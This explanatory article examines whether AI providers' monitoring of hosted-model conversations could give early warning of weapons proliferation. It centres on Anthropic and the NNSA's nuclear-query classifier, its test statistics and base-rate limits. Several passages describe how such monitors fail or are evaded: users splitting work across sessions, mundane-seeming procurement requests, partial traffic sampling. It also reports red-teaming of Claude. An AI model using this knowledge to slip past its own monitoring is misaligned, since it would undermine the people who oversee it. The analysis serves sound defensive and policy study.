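# Monitoring of hosted AI models as an early warning of weapons proliferation

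## What inspectors can see, and what an AI provider may see earlier

Monitoring hosted AI models for early warning means searching the requests that people send to commercial AI systems for signs that someone is trying to make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. The spread of such weapons to states or groups that do not have them is called proliferation. Users can reach a hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through the servers of the company that runs it, called the provider. Every request therefore passes through machines the provider controls and can leave a record there. By contrast, anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run them, and the developer sees none of the requests.

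Secret nuclear programmes have mostly been discovered through their buildings, purchases or nuclear material, all of which appear after someone has begun to work out what the project needs. If that person puts questions to a hosted model, the provider may hold the earliest trace of the project outside the project itself. Part of what such monitoring requires already exists, since Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency have built a classifier (an automated system that labels conversations as concerning or benign) for nuclear queries. But a trace in a company's records does not by itself amount to a warning, and looking for one means examining the conversations of everyone who asks about reactors or pathogens, nearly all of whom have ordinary reasons to ask.

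Nuclear weapons are the best test case for the idea because a system for detecting them has existed for decades, and what it misses is well known.

### The stages of a weapons effort

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment is an industrial process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it out. Making fissile material is the slow and conspicuous part of the work. The table divides a weapons programme into six stages and lists what each outside party could notice. The order is approximate because real programmes run several stages at once. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear activity around the world.

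| Stage | IAEA | Intelligence services | Exporters | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Nothing | An informant or an intercepted message, with luck | Nothing | Little, unless someone asks what such a project would take |
| Study and design | Fuel research that the state itself declares | Recruitment of specialists, communications | At most an enquiry about price | Questions, drafts and calculations, if the staff use a hosted model |
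| Procurement | Export reports from some states | Trade, finance and shipping data | The order, the buyer, the stated use | Questions about suppliers and export rules |
| Construction | Sites that the state declares, and others if a doubt arises | Satellite images | Repeat orders | Engineering questions, much like those about any other plant |
| Production of fissile material | Measurements, seals, cameras, environmental samples | Heat, emissions, traffic around the site | Spare parts | Questions about faults and maintenance |
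| Assembly of the weapon | Very little | An informant or an intercepted message | A few specialised parts | Questions, if anyone still needs to ask |

The IAEA's column is fullest near the bottom, then almost blank again in the last row. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large plants, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories or in buildings scattered around the country. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on fissile material, which every weapons programme needs and which is a sign that one exists. Study and design are hard to detect for much the same reason as assembly. They need people, desks and computers, which every country has in quantity, and Allison and Herzog add that simulation can now replace some of the full-scale testing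 that outsiders might once have observed.

A further difficulty with the first row is that there may be no decision to detect. Allison and Herzog, following the political scientist Vipin Narang, distinguish between states that hide a weapons programme, states that sprint openly for a bomb, and states that hedge. A hedging state builds up its technical ability under a lawful civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to build a weapon. Its engineers could repeatedly ask a hosted model about enrichment and truthfully say that the work was for power reactors.

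### Why inspectors follow the material

Safeguards are the inspections, records and measurements the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's overview describes them as, among other things, "an early warning mechanism". How early they can give warning depends on what the states agreed to.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, such an agreement covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, and its exclusive purpose is to verify that none of this material goes into weapons. The whole system depends on tracking nuclear material, which inspectors do by comparing a plant's records with their own measurements, sealing containers and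 running cameras in storage halls. The procedures don't cover ore in a mine, and they apply in full only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

This is sensible because inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, and a government has to explain any shortfall, but they have no way to measure an allegation about what a government is thinking. States were also more willing to open their power stations than their ministries. When the IAEA plans its work in a country, it maps the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain enough material for one weapon. The glossary explicitly excludes any judgement about whether the state intends to take those routes. Each route ends when the material is in metal form, so the analysis does not cover what happens to the metal afterwards in a workshop.

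The glossary also gives planning estimates of "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimates run from seven to ten days for material that is already suitable metal up to between three and twelve months for uranium that still needs enrichment. All of them assume that the necessary plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, and that it has already made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The inspection schedule is therefore set as if study, design and much of the workshop activity were already finished. This is prudent, since an inspector who assumed otherwise might come too late. It also means that safeguards offer days or months of notice at the end of an effort that may have taken years, and an AI provider might be able to add some warning during those years.

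Comprehensive agreements formally cover both declared and undeclared material. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* acknowledges that experience in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that safeguards worked well on declared material and facilities but were poorly suited to finding undeclared ones. In response, the agency's board approved a further agreement in 1997 that a state may add to its existing one.

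The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the industrial steps from mining through enrichment and reactor use to waste), even where no nuclear material is involved. The state must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, report its exports of listed equipment each quarter, and set out its approved fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples at places the state never declared, to look for the tiny particles that nuclear work leaves behind. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby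 location or in some other way.

So the protocol extends only a short way back towards the study stage. States must declare research on the fuel cycle, which does not include calculations about a weapon. They also write the declarations themselves, and a state is unlikely to list a laboratory it wants to hide. The protocol forbids the agency to check declarations mechanically or systematically, so a visit to an unexpected place usually requires a mismatch between what the state said and what an export report, a satellite image or a foreign intelligence service suggests. Inspectors therefore need leads, which the protocol lets them follow much better than before.

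The Additional Protocol applies only in states that have accepted it. The IAEA reports that in 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 31 states with no protocol. The numbers had barely changed by June 2026, when an EU statement to the agency's board again listed 75 states with the full conclusion, and 63 still under evaluation.

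### How much stood before anyone noticed

Allison and Herzog count four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that the international community has uncovered since 1991: North Korea's restarted programme and those of Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq, Iran and Syria had each built at least part of a facility before their efforts were discovered.

Iraq had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In 1991, the year of the Gulf War, outsiders found that it also had an extensive secret programme, including plants for enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort isotopes. The safeguards system had largely missed the programme because Iraq used undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad, and inspectors lacked both the information and the access to link the purchases to the sites.

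In 2002, undeclared Iranian facilities for enrichment and heavy water came to light. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. The Additional Protocol had existed for five years by then, but Iran had not brought one into force. The IAEA did not find Syria's undeclared reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel destroyed from the air in 2007.

These are the strongest cases for wanting an earlier signal. In all three, people studied, designed, ordered and built for years, and the system meant to detect such work did so late or never. The cases are weaker evidence that AI providers could supply that signal, because none of the programmes had an AI model to consult and each had state scientists to consult instead. There is also a selection problem, because Allison and Herzog count efforts that had gone "beyond basic research". A project that an intelligence service spotted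 in its first year and that quiet diplomacy then ended would not be on such a list. Three programmes reached construction undetected, but nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many others were detected and stopped earlier.

The discoveries also depended on access and attention that can disappear. The IAEA (2026) records Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to fully monitor the programme since that year because Iran suspended cooperation. The agency now knows less about sites it once knew well. Technology may also make secret programmes harder to detect. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 specialists that cast doubt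 on several old assumptions, including that outsiders can find a clandestine weapons programme. These are opinions, and the interviewees did not have to agree with one another, but the doubt about detection is consistent with the trend towards smaller equipment and more simulation.

### What a provider holds

An AI provider's records describe how people use its model, not nuclear material. They include what the user typed, any files the user uploaded, and what the model answered. Account data typically includes an email address or phone number, perhaps a name, and billing details if the user pays. The network connection also provides the time of each session, some information about the device, and an internet address that often gives a rough location. How long the provider keeps these records depends on the product, the contract and the law.

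Providers can identify some users more easily than others. An individual subscriber who pays by card is fairly easy to name. But many requests reach a model through another company's software, and the provider may then know only that company, not the user. Similarly, a university or ministry can have thousands of users on a single business account.

The text is more revealing in sequence. An exporter sees an order for a pump and a customs officer sees a crate, but a provider can also see what the same person asked last month and what they asked after getting the answer. Suppose an account holder asks how uranium enrichment works, as students do every day. Over the following weeks, the same person asks which equipment needs an export licence, then how to buy it without one, and then how to hide a building's purpose from the authorities. No single question proves much, and the first is innocent,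 but their order begins to look like a plan.

A weapons-relevant request is one for help that would advance the making, acquisition or use of such a weapon. It is evidence about the person who wrote it, whether or not the model helps. A refusal often produces more evidence, because people who are refused tend to explain themselves. Their explanation may point to a legitimate purpose, such as a university course, or it may not. If the model confidently gives a wrong answer, the planner gains nothing of value, but the record still shows what the planner wanted. The case for monitoring therefore does not depend on how much AI models help with weapons, which has long been disputed. Even someone who thinks they help very little could favour monitoring who asks.

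A user's questions to a model show interest but don't establish intent. Novelists, arms-control students, journalists and people testing the model's limits all write things that would look alarming coming from a weapons designer. A request also doesn't show that the person could carry anything out. The IAEA's evidence has the opposite weakness, because missing plutonium shows a capability but leaves its purpose open to dispute. The provider's and inspectors' records would be most useful together, if there were a way to combine them.

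### From a request to a warning

For a request to become a useful warning, five things have to happen, each of them after the one before:

1. The planner uses a hosted model. Call this $H$.
2. The provider keeps the request, and a machine or a person examines it ($K$).
3. The examination recognises it as weapons-relevant ($R$).
4. The provider tells someone outside who has responsibility for such matters ($T$).
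5. The recipient can act on the information while acting still makes a difference ($A$).

The chance that a given weapons effort produces a useful warning $W$ is then the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(W) = P(H)\,P(K \mid H)\,P(R \mid H,K)\,P(T \mid H,K,R)\,P(A \mid H,K,R,T)$$

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the planner uses a hosted model, an 80% chance that the provider keeps and examines the requests, a 60% chance that it recognises them, a 50% chance that it tells an authority, and a 50% chance that the authority can do something useful. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the chance that all five happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

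Most public attention goes to the third step, because that is where the technical work is. In the invented example, a flawless classifier would raise $P(R \mid H,K)$ from 0.6 to 1 and the final figure from 6% to 10%. Making sure that the provider always reported what it recognised, which is a matter of company policy and law, would raise the final figure from 6% to 12%. The ranking depends on the numbers chosen, but a zero at any step means no warnings, however strong the other steps are, as when a superb classifier sends alerts that nobody receives.

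The conditions after the bars in the formula limit which statistics can be used for each factor. A classifier's score on test conversations is at best a stand-in for $P(R \mid H,K)$, which concerns real planners who chose to use a hosted model. These planners may be less cautious or less expert than others, and either trait could make them easier to recognise. There may also be too few of them for a good estimate. The factor refers to the planner and not to any single message, so someone who comes back many times gives the provider many chances to recognise them. Those chances are not independent, because a classifier that misreads a person's phrasing once will probably misread it again.

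If 94 efforts in 100 produce no warning, the absence of a warning tells us almost nothing, because it is nearly as likely when a programme exists as when it does not. Inspectors have a clear advantage here. The IAEA's stated aim is to provide credible assurance that states are keeping their commitments, and it can offer some because it has a declared inventory to check against. An AI provider has no such inventory of weapons planners, so it can warn of a possible programme but can never give assurance that none exists.

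The argument for pursuing a six in a hundred chance of a warning is that the provider already has the conversations on its servers, the potential harm is enormous, and a warning at the study stage would come before anything else in the table. Monitoring may also deter states that fear early detection, and the IAEA's glossary names such deterrence as one of the objectives of safeguards. A planner who avoids hosted models for fear of being noticed generates no warning, but also loses the use of them. However, the formula leaves out the people whom the provider flags by mistake. When real planners are very rare, these people can far outnumber the planners it catches, even with an accurate classifier. The formula also counts warnings that only repeat what an intelligence service already knew.

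### States and small groups

The first factor, whether the planner uses a hosted model, probably differs more between kinds of planner than any of the others.

A state that wants a bomb employs physicists and engineers. Allison and Herzog estimate that about ten technologically advanced members of the non-proliferation treaty have complete fuel-cycle knowledge but have not built weapons. For such a state, the main constraint is the political decision to build them. Its specialists have little reason to send sensitive work to a foreign company's server, and if they want an AI model, they can run an open-weight one on their own machines. If the chance of a state programme using a hosted model were 5% instead of 50%, and the other invented numbers stayed the same, the product would fall from 6% to 0.6%.

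That may be too pessimistic. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's argument that states struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so a government's staff will arrive knowing how to use it. They worry that this makes proliferation easier, but it also means that a procurement clerk or junior engineer who uses a commercial chatbot for everything else may use it for this too. Big secret programmes employ many people, and not all of them will know what the project is or how careful they ought to be. It seems fair to expect that a provider would see small pieces of evidence from a state programme, mostly about purchasing and ordinary engineering, and that these would mean something only to an analyst who already had other reasons to look.

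Small groups differ in nearly every respect. They have few experts or none, so they have more to ask, and police can act on a named individual. But a group seeking a nuclear weapon may not ask the questions a weapons specialist would look for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond a non-state group, but that a crude device is possible with information that is already public. The obstacle is getting nuclear material, most of which is kept behind guards and barriers. The specialists they consulted expected AI to help most with choosing a facility to attack and planning the attack, though some doubted that the newest models add much here, since software for sifting large amounts of information is not new.

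The Frontier Model Forum observes in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that, because the bottleneck is material rather than knowledge, it is hard to identify nuclear information that is dangerous by itself, apart from the threat to a particular installation. The forum is an association of AI developers that funded and co-hosted the workshops on which Lackner and Kara report, so the two documents count as one body of opinion. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because an AI company cannot readily test for threats whose details governments have classified. For the warning chain, the material bottleneck means that a group working toward a nuclear device might ask mostly about alarms, fences, staff and transport, as would any burglar or saboteur and many security consultants. A classifier trained on weapons physics could miss all of these questions.

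Much of this is reversed for biological weapons. The forum notes that the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security arrangements which biosecurity lacks. Biology has no close equivalent of fissile material, which is indispensable to a nuclear weapon, takes a factory to make, and can be tracked by inspectors to the gram. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has only a small support unit and no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA or, for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A small group could thus take a pathogen from study to production without encountering anyone whose job is to look for such work. There would be fewer other sources of warning than in the nuclear case, so a provider's record could matter more, but it would also be harder to corroborate because whoever received the warning could not ask an international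 inspector to check. National police and health authorities would have to investigate, starting from the conversation and whatever else they could find out about the person who wrote it.

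## The nuclear-query classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

Recognition is the only one of the five steps between a request and a useful warning for which Anthropic has published test results. In August 2025 the company announced a classifier for nuclear queries, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, and the department's national laboratories. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts in the test and none of the benign ones. Those are good scores, but about three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas weapons planners are extremely rare among real users. That difference largely determines how useful the classifier can be as a source of warnings.

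### How the two sides built it without sharing secrets

The collaboration began with tests of whether Claude would give dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Red-teaming means that experts attack a system to find its weak points, here by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in such a place before. The work was secret because judging whether an answer is dangerous requires comparing it with what weapons specialists know, and much of that is classified.

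After about a year of examining the model, the partners moved on to examining what people ask it. According to Anthropic, the NNSA used what its testers had learned to list risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of security classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

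The partners then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which they made up for the purpose, because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels against the expected ones. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and they repeated the process.

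This let the NNSA help Anthropic build the classifier without reading anyone's chats or revealing secrets. Anthropic hopes other AI companies will copy the method. The drawback is that Anthropic cannot tell whether the list omits an indicator too secret to share, and the NNSA cannot tell how the classifier behaves on conversations the agency never sees.

The classifier was already running on what Anthropic called "a percentage of Claude traffic" when it was announced, but the company did not give the percentage. Anthropic described the deployment as monitoring and as an experimental addition to its system for finding misuse. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) instead described a tool that could block concerning conversations, and gave building nuclear reactors as an example, although Anthropic described nuclear energy as a benign topic. The difference between blocking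 and monitoring matters for early warning because blocking an answer may prevent some harm, but it produces a warning only if someone also looks at what the tool blocked and who was asking.

### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged 94.8% of concerning conversations (the detection rate) and no benign ones (false positives). Overall, it labelled 96.2% of conversations correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected because they were harmful conversations labelled benign.

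Anthropic did not state how many of the prompts were concerning, but simple arithmetic gives the answer. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a missed concerning one. If $p$ is the share of concerning prompts, then

$$0.052\,p = 1 - 0.962 = 0.038, \qquad p = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

The published figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, though rounding allows anything from about 71% to 75%. Of the 300 prompts, then, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

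There is nothing improper about such a mix. A test needs plenty of concerning prompts to measure detection at all, and 220 give a fairly firm result: the usual 95% range around 94.8% runs from about 91% to 97%. But 80 benign prompts are too few to say much about false positives. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false positive among 80 benign prompts is $(1-f)^{80}$. Setting this to 5% gives

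$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/80} \approx 0.037$$

A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign nuclear conversations would therefore have had a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the partners would have needed the classifier to handle about 3,000 benign prompts without a mistake.

The 96.2% accuracy figure is the least informative of the three because it depends on the proportion of benign prompts in the test. If half the prompts had been benign, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. In real traffic, where nearly all prompts are benign, a program that never flagged anything would score higher than both.

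These margins are also reliable only if the test prompts resembled real conversations, and Anthropic's account gives reasons to doubt that they did. Anthropic describes the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges and says that real traffic turned out "more complex and surprising". Axios also reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the published scores come from prompts that had already guided adjustments to the classifier, they probably overstate its accuracy. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

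### Rare planners among millions of conversations

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly concerning. Nobody knows it for nuclear weapons, so the numbers in this example are invented, except for the 94.8% detection rate. Suppose a provider examines 10 million conversations, 10 of which are concerning, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, which is much lower than the test could establish. The classifier would flag about 9.5 of the 10 concerning conversations and about 10,000 of the others.

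For a base rate $b$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are true is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

In the example, about 1 in 1,060 flags is true. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because it would add only half a true flag on average and leave the 10,000 false ones. Halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 of them. The false-positive rate therefore matters most for this purpose, but it is the figure that Anthropic's test measured least well.

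A provider can send flagged conversations to a second stage of review before acting on them. This stage may be another automated system, a human reviewer or both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones.

| Invented example | Concerning conversations | Benign conversations | Share that is truly concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
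| After the classifier | about 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,060 |
| After the second stage | about 8.5 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

Specialists could carefully read a hundred or so conversations, and one in thirteen is a respectable yield for an investigator, but it is a poor basis for treating any one of those people as a suspect. The improvement depends on the second stage having information that the classifier lacked. A second classifier built from the same indicators would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and would clear far fewer than 99% of the false flags.

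The example is harsh in one respect, because it applies the same false-positive rate to all traffic. Most people ask Claude about code, letters or homework, and a nuclear classifier should almost never flag those conversations. Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare. Suppose only 10,000 of the 10 million touch on nuclear matters and every false flag comes from those. Even at a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which the test could not rule out, the classifier would raise only 370 false flags, and about 1 flag in 40 would be true. After the same second stage, about 4 false flags and 8.5 true ones would remain, so most would be right.

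Given its published test scores, the classifier could therefore either overwhelm reviewers with false alarms or be useful to them. The outcome depends on how many ordinary nuclear conversations there are and how often the classifier wrongly flags them, and Anthropic has published neither number.

A provider can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller population. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a search in biology. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a handful had notable potential for harm as well as benefit, a far higher share than ten in ten million. However, the method requires the provider to know where its users work, and it puts scientists under suspicion because of their employer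 before anyone has read what they wrote.

Anthropic's enforcement statistics show that it sometimes bans accounts by mistake. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed. Most banned users never appealed, so this fraction is not the error rate for all bans. It also isn't the nuclear classifier's error rate, because the figures cover every kind of violation, including the use of Claude from unsupported countries. Anthropic gives no separate figure for nuclear cases.

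### Examining part of the traffic

The example so far counted conversations, but an authority that receives a warning cares about people, and someone planning a weapon may come back many times. This helps to offset the fact that the classifier runs on only some of the traffic. Take an invented coverage of 10%. A single concerning conversation then has a chance of 0.10 × 0.948, or about 9.5%, of being in the sample and drawing a flag. If a planner has 20 such conversations and each is an independent trial, the chance of at least one flag is

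$$1 - (1 - 0.0948)^{20} \approx 0.86$$

With five conversations, the chance is 39%. Partial coverage would therefore be a weak defence against someone who asks one dangerous question, but it could be quite good at detecting a project that goes on for months.

The chance of flagging a planner who returns repeatedly depends on whether conversations are sampled independently. If the provider examined every conversation in 10% of accounts, rather than 10% of conversations across all accounts, a planner's 20 conversations would all be in the sample or all outside it. The chance of a flag would then be about 10%, however often the planner returned. Anthropic has not said how it selects the traffic.

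The classifier's errors would also not be independent if it repeatedly misclassified one person's phrasing. In the extreme case, it would detect either everything a given planner writes or none of it. If it detected everything from 94.8% of planners and nothing from the rest, and the provider sampled conversations at random, the chance of at least one flag would fall from 86% to 83%. This kind of dependence therefore lowers the chance of a flag only slightly, provided that the average detection rate is right.

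The more serious problem is that the average detection rate may not apply to every user. Someone who works on one part of a project may ask only about pumps, welding or customs forms. If the classifier recognised 5% of such conversations instead of 94.8%, the chance of at least one flag from 20 of them at 10% coverage would be under 10%, even if each conversation had an independent chance of being flagged. The test does not show how often the classifier would recognise such conversations, because its concerning prompts were clear examples.

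A provider's records are valuable because they can show a sequence of questions, which a single flag does not. At 10% coverage, the provider examines on average two of the planner's 20 conversations. To see how the questions developed, a reviewer has to read the other 18, which is possible only if the company has kept them and allows its staff to open them. Repeated use also makes innocent people more likely to be flagged, because the classifier has many more chances to wrongly flag a reactor engineer who uses Claude every day than a casual user.

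### News from the Middle East, and the company's own testers

In live traffic, the classifier soon made errors that had not appeared in the test. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic does not name the events, but Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities two months before the announcement.

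Anthropic resolved these cases with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about how fast a country could enrich its uranium might come from a newspaper reader or from someone with a weapons project. Reviewing it alongside many similar questions from the same week makes it much easier to recognise as discussion of current events. Anthropic reports that the added context led to the correct label.

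This is evidence that a second stage can use information the classifier lacks, as the base-rate example required. Anthropic does not report how many flags there were, what share the second stage cleared, or how many true flags it might clear by mistake, so we cannot tell how well it performs. A procedure that recognises groups of harmless conversations can also clear a harmful one grouped with them, which is why the invented example above assumed that the second stage lost a tenth of the true flags.

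Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught truly concerning content. In its example, some of Anthropic's own red-teamers were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was in operation, and it flagged the prompts. This shows that the classifier works. In one way it was a better test than the synthetic prompts, because the red-teamers did not write their requests with the classifier in mind and sent them through the live system.

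Red-team tests of the classifier are weaker evidence of how well it would detect real proliferators. A red-teamer tries to write something alarming, while someone planning a weapon wants a useful answer and has good reason to sound unremarkable. A careless or inexperienced planner might write much as the testers did, but a trained engineer in a state programme probably would not, and most of that engineer's questions might be harmless individually. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any real planner among the people flagged.

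Without such cases, nobody can calculate a detection rate for real proliferators, and longer deployment alone will not provide one. The calculation requires a count of the conversations the classifier missed. To find those, someone would have to read the conversations it labeled benign, which at the hypothetical base rate would mean reading millions of chats in the hope of finding one. A more practical test would have specialists who have not seen the indicators carry out a long mock project on Claude, and would mix their conversations with those of real nuclear engineers who had agreed to take part. This would still be a simulation, but far more demanding than a test on 300 clear examples.

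### Khlaaf's objection

The best-known criticism of the project concerns what Claude knows, and it would apply even if every flag were correct. For *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an article in the magazine WIRED, Gault (2025) asked Heidy Khlaaf about this. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. According to the summary on the institute's page for the article, she regards the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre.

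She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If that data never included nuclear secrets, Claude has none to reveal, and a classifier that guards them is pointless. She sees the classifier as a way to take credit for preventing something that could not have happened.

Anthropic's published case for the classifier contains a partial answer to Khlaaf's criticism. The company argues that it needs to keep watching whether its models could provide dangerous knowledge, because they are becoming more capable and the physics of reactors and weapons overlaps. It does not claim that Claude can already supply a working design, but it makes sense to build a detector before the danger appears. If public information is enough for a crude device, as Lackner and Kara judged, an assistant might also be of some use to a planner by explaining and organising that information, without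 revealing any secrets. Their specialists had doubts about how much the newest models add, though, which gives Khlaaf some support.

The disagreement is partly about the classifier's purpose. Its value as a barrier depends on how much help it prevents, so Khlaaf is right if Claude can't give any. The criticism is fair because Anthropic does present the classifier partly as a barrier, warning that a system that is too permissive could assist bad actors. But the classifier could still provide early warning, because a request is evidence regardless of what Claude knows.

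Part of the objection still applies to early warning, though. The NNSA based its indicators on a year of red-teaming Claude. If Claude had no secrets to reveal, the testers may have learned more about the model's limits than about how a weapons programme would use it. The indicators would then reflect what specialists thought to ask, which may or may not resemble what a planner would ask. The charge of theatre would also be justified if nobody acted on the flags, however accurate they were. Anthropic's announcement explains how the classifier labels a conversation and how a later step corrects the label, but not who outside the company would hear about a confirmed case.

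### The weapons developers Anthropic found in 2026

A year after the announcement, Anthropic published better evidence of how real weapons developers use Claude. Its September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, which include biological misuse and developing conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear cases is only weak evidence that nobody tried to use Claude to develop nuclear weapons, because Anthropic published a selection of its most notable cases, might have reasons to keep a nuclear case quiet, and cannot report what it did not detect.

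The report shows that people in serious weapons programmes do use a foreign company's hosted model, which had been open to doubt. Of the six cases involving conventional weapons, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, its members asked Claude why within hours. Outsiders rarely see such evidence of how far a weapons programme has got.

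The way Anthropic found these people suggests that a classifier that labels one conversation at a time may not be enough to catch them. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all, and the group had spread its work so that no single session showed the whole purpose. Anthropic attributes the discovery to its internal investigations into suspected weapons development. In one of the Chinese cases, content flagged by the safeguards helped investigators link the user to military research institutions. People still had to connect the flags with other information about the accounts.

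In one of the Russian cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers and draft requests for quotes. Anthropic notes that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. A clerk in a secret nuclear programme might use a chatbot for similar office work, and a list of indicators about weapons physics would probably miss both of them. However, the manager's briefings to a superior openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, so anyone who read all of the account's activity could have seen the evidence.

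The biological cases show that a classifier can successfully prompt an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because of both the worrying content and the plan to do the work at a military research institute. It found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

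In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were trained researchers working on new compounds with possible medical uses. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such highly technical fields. It also observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. If the same holds for nuclear work, the nuclear classifier will tend to catch most easily the people least able to build anything. They may still be worth catching, since a small group with little expertise could plan an attack on a nuclear site, but they are not the people behind state programmes like those that inspectors missed in Iraq, Iran and Syria.

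### The partnership since February 2026

The classifier's indicators came from a government agency, but Anthropic's relations with the government broke down six months after the announcement. O'Brien and Toropin reported in February 2026 that the administration had told all US agencies to stop using the company's products (*Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute arose over military use, because Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). President Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

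The order may not have covered the classifier. It told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, whereas in this project Anthropic uses the agency's knowledge. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own servers and can keep running without the NNSA. But the red-teaming that produced the indicators required the agency to use Claude, which probably could not continue under the order. Neither side appears to have announced the outcome of the review.

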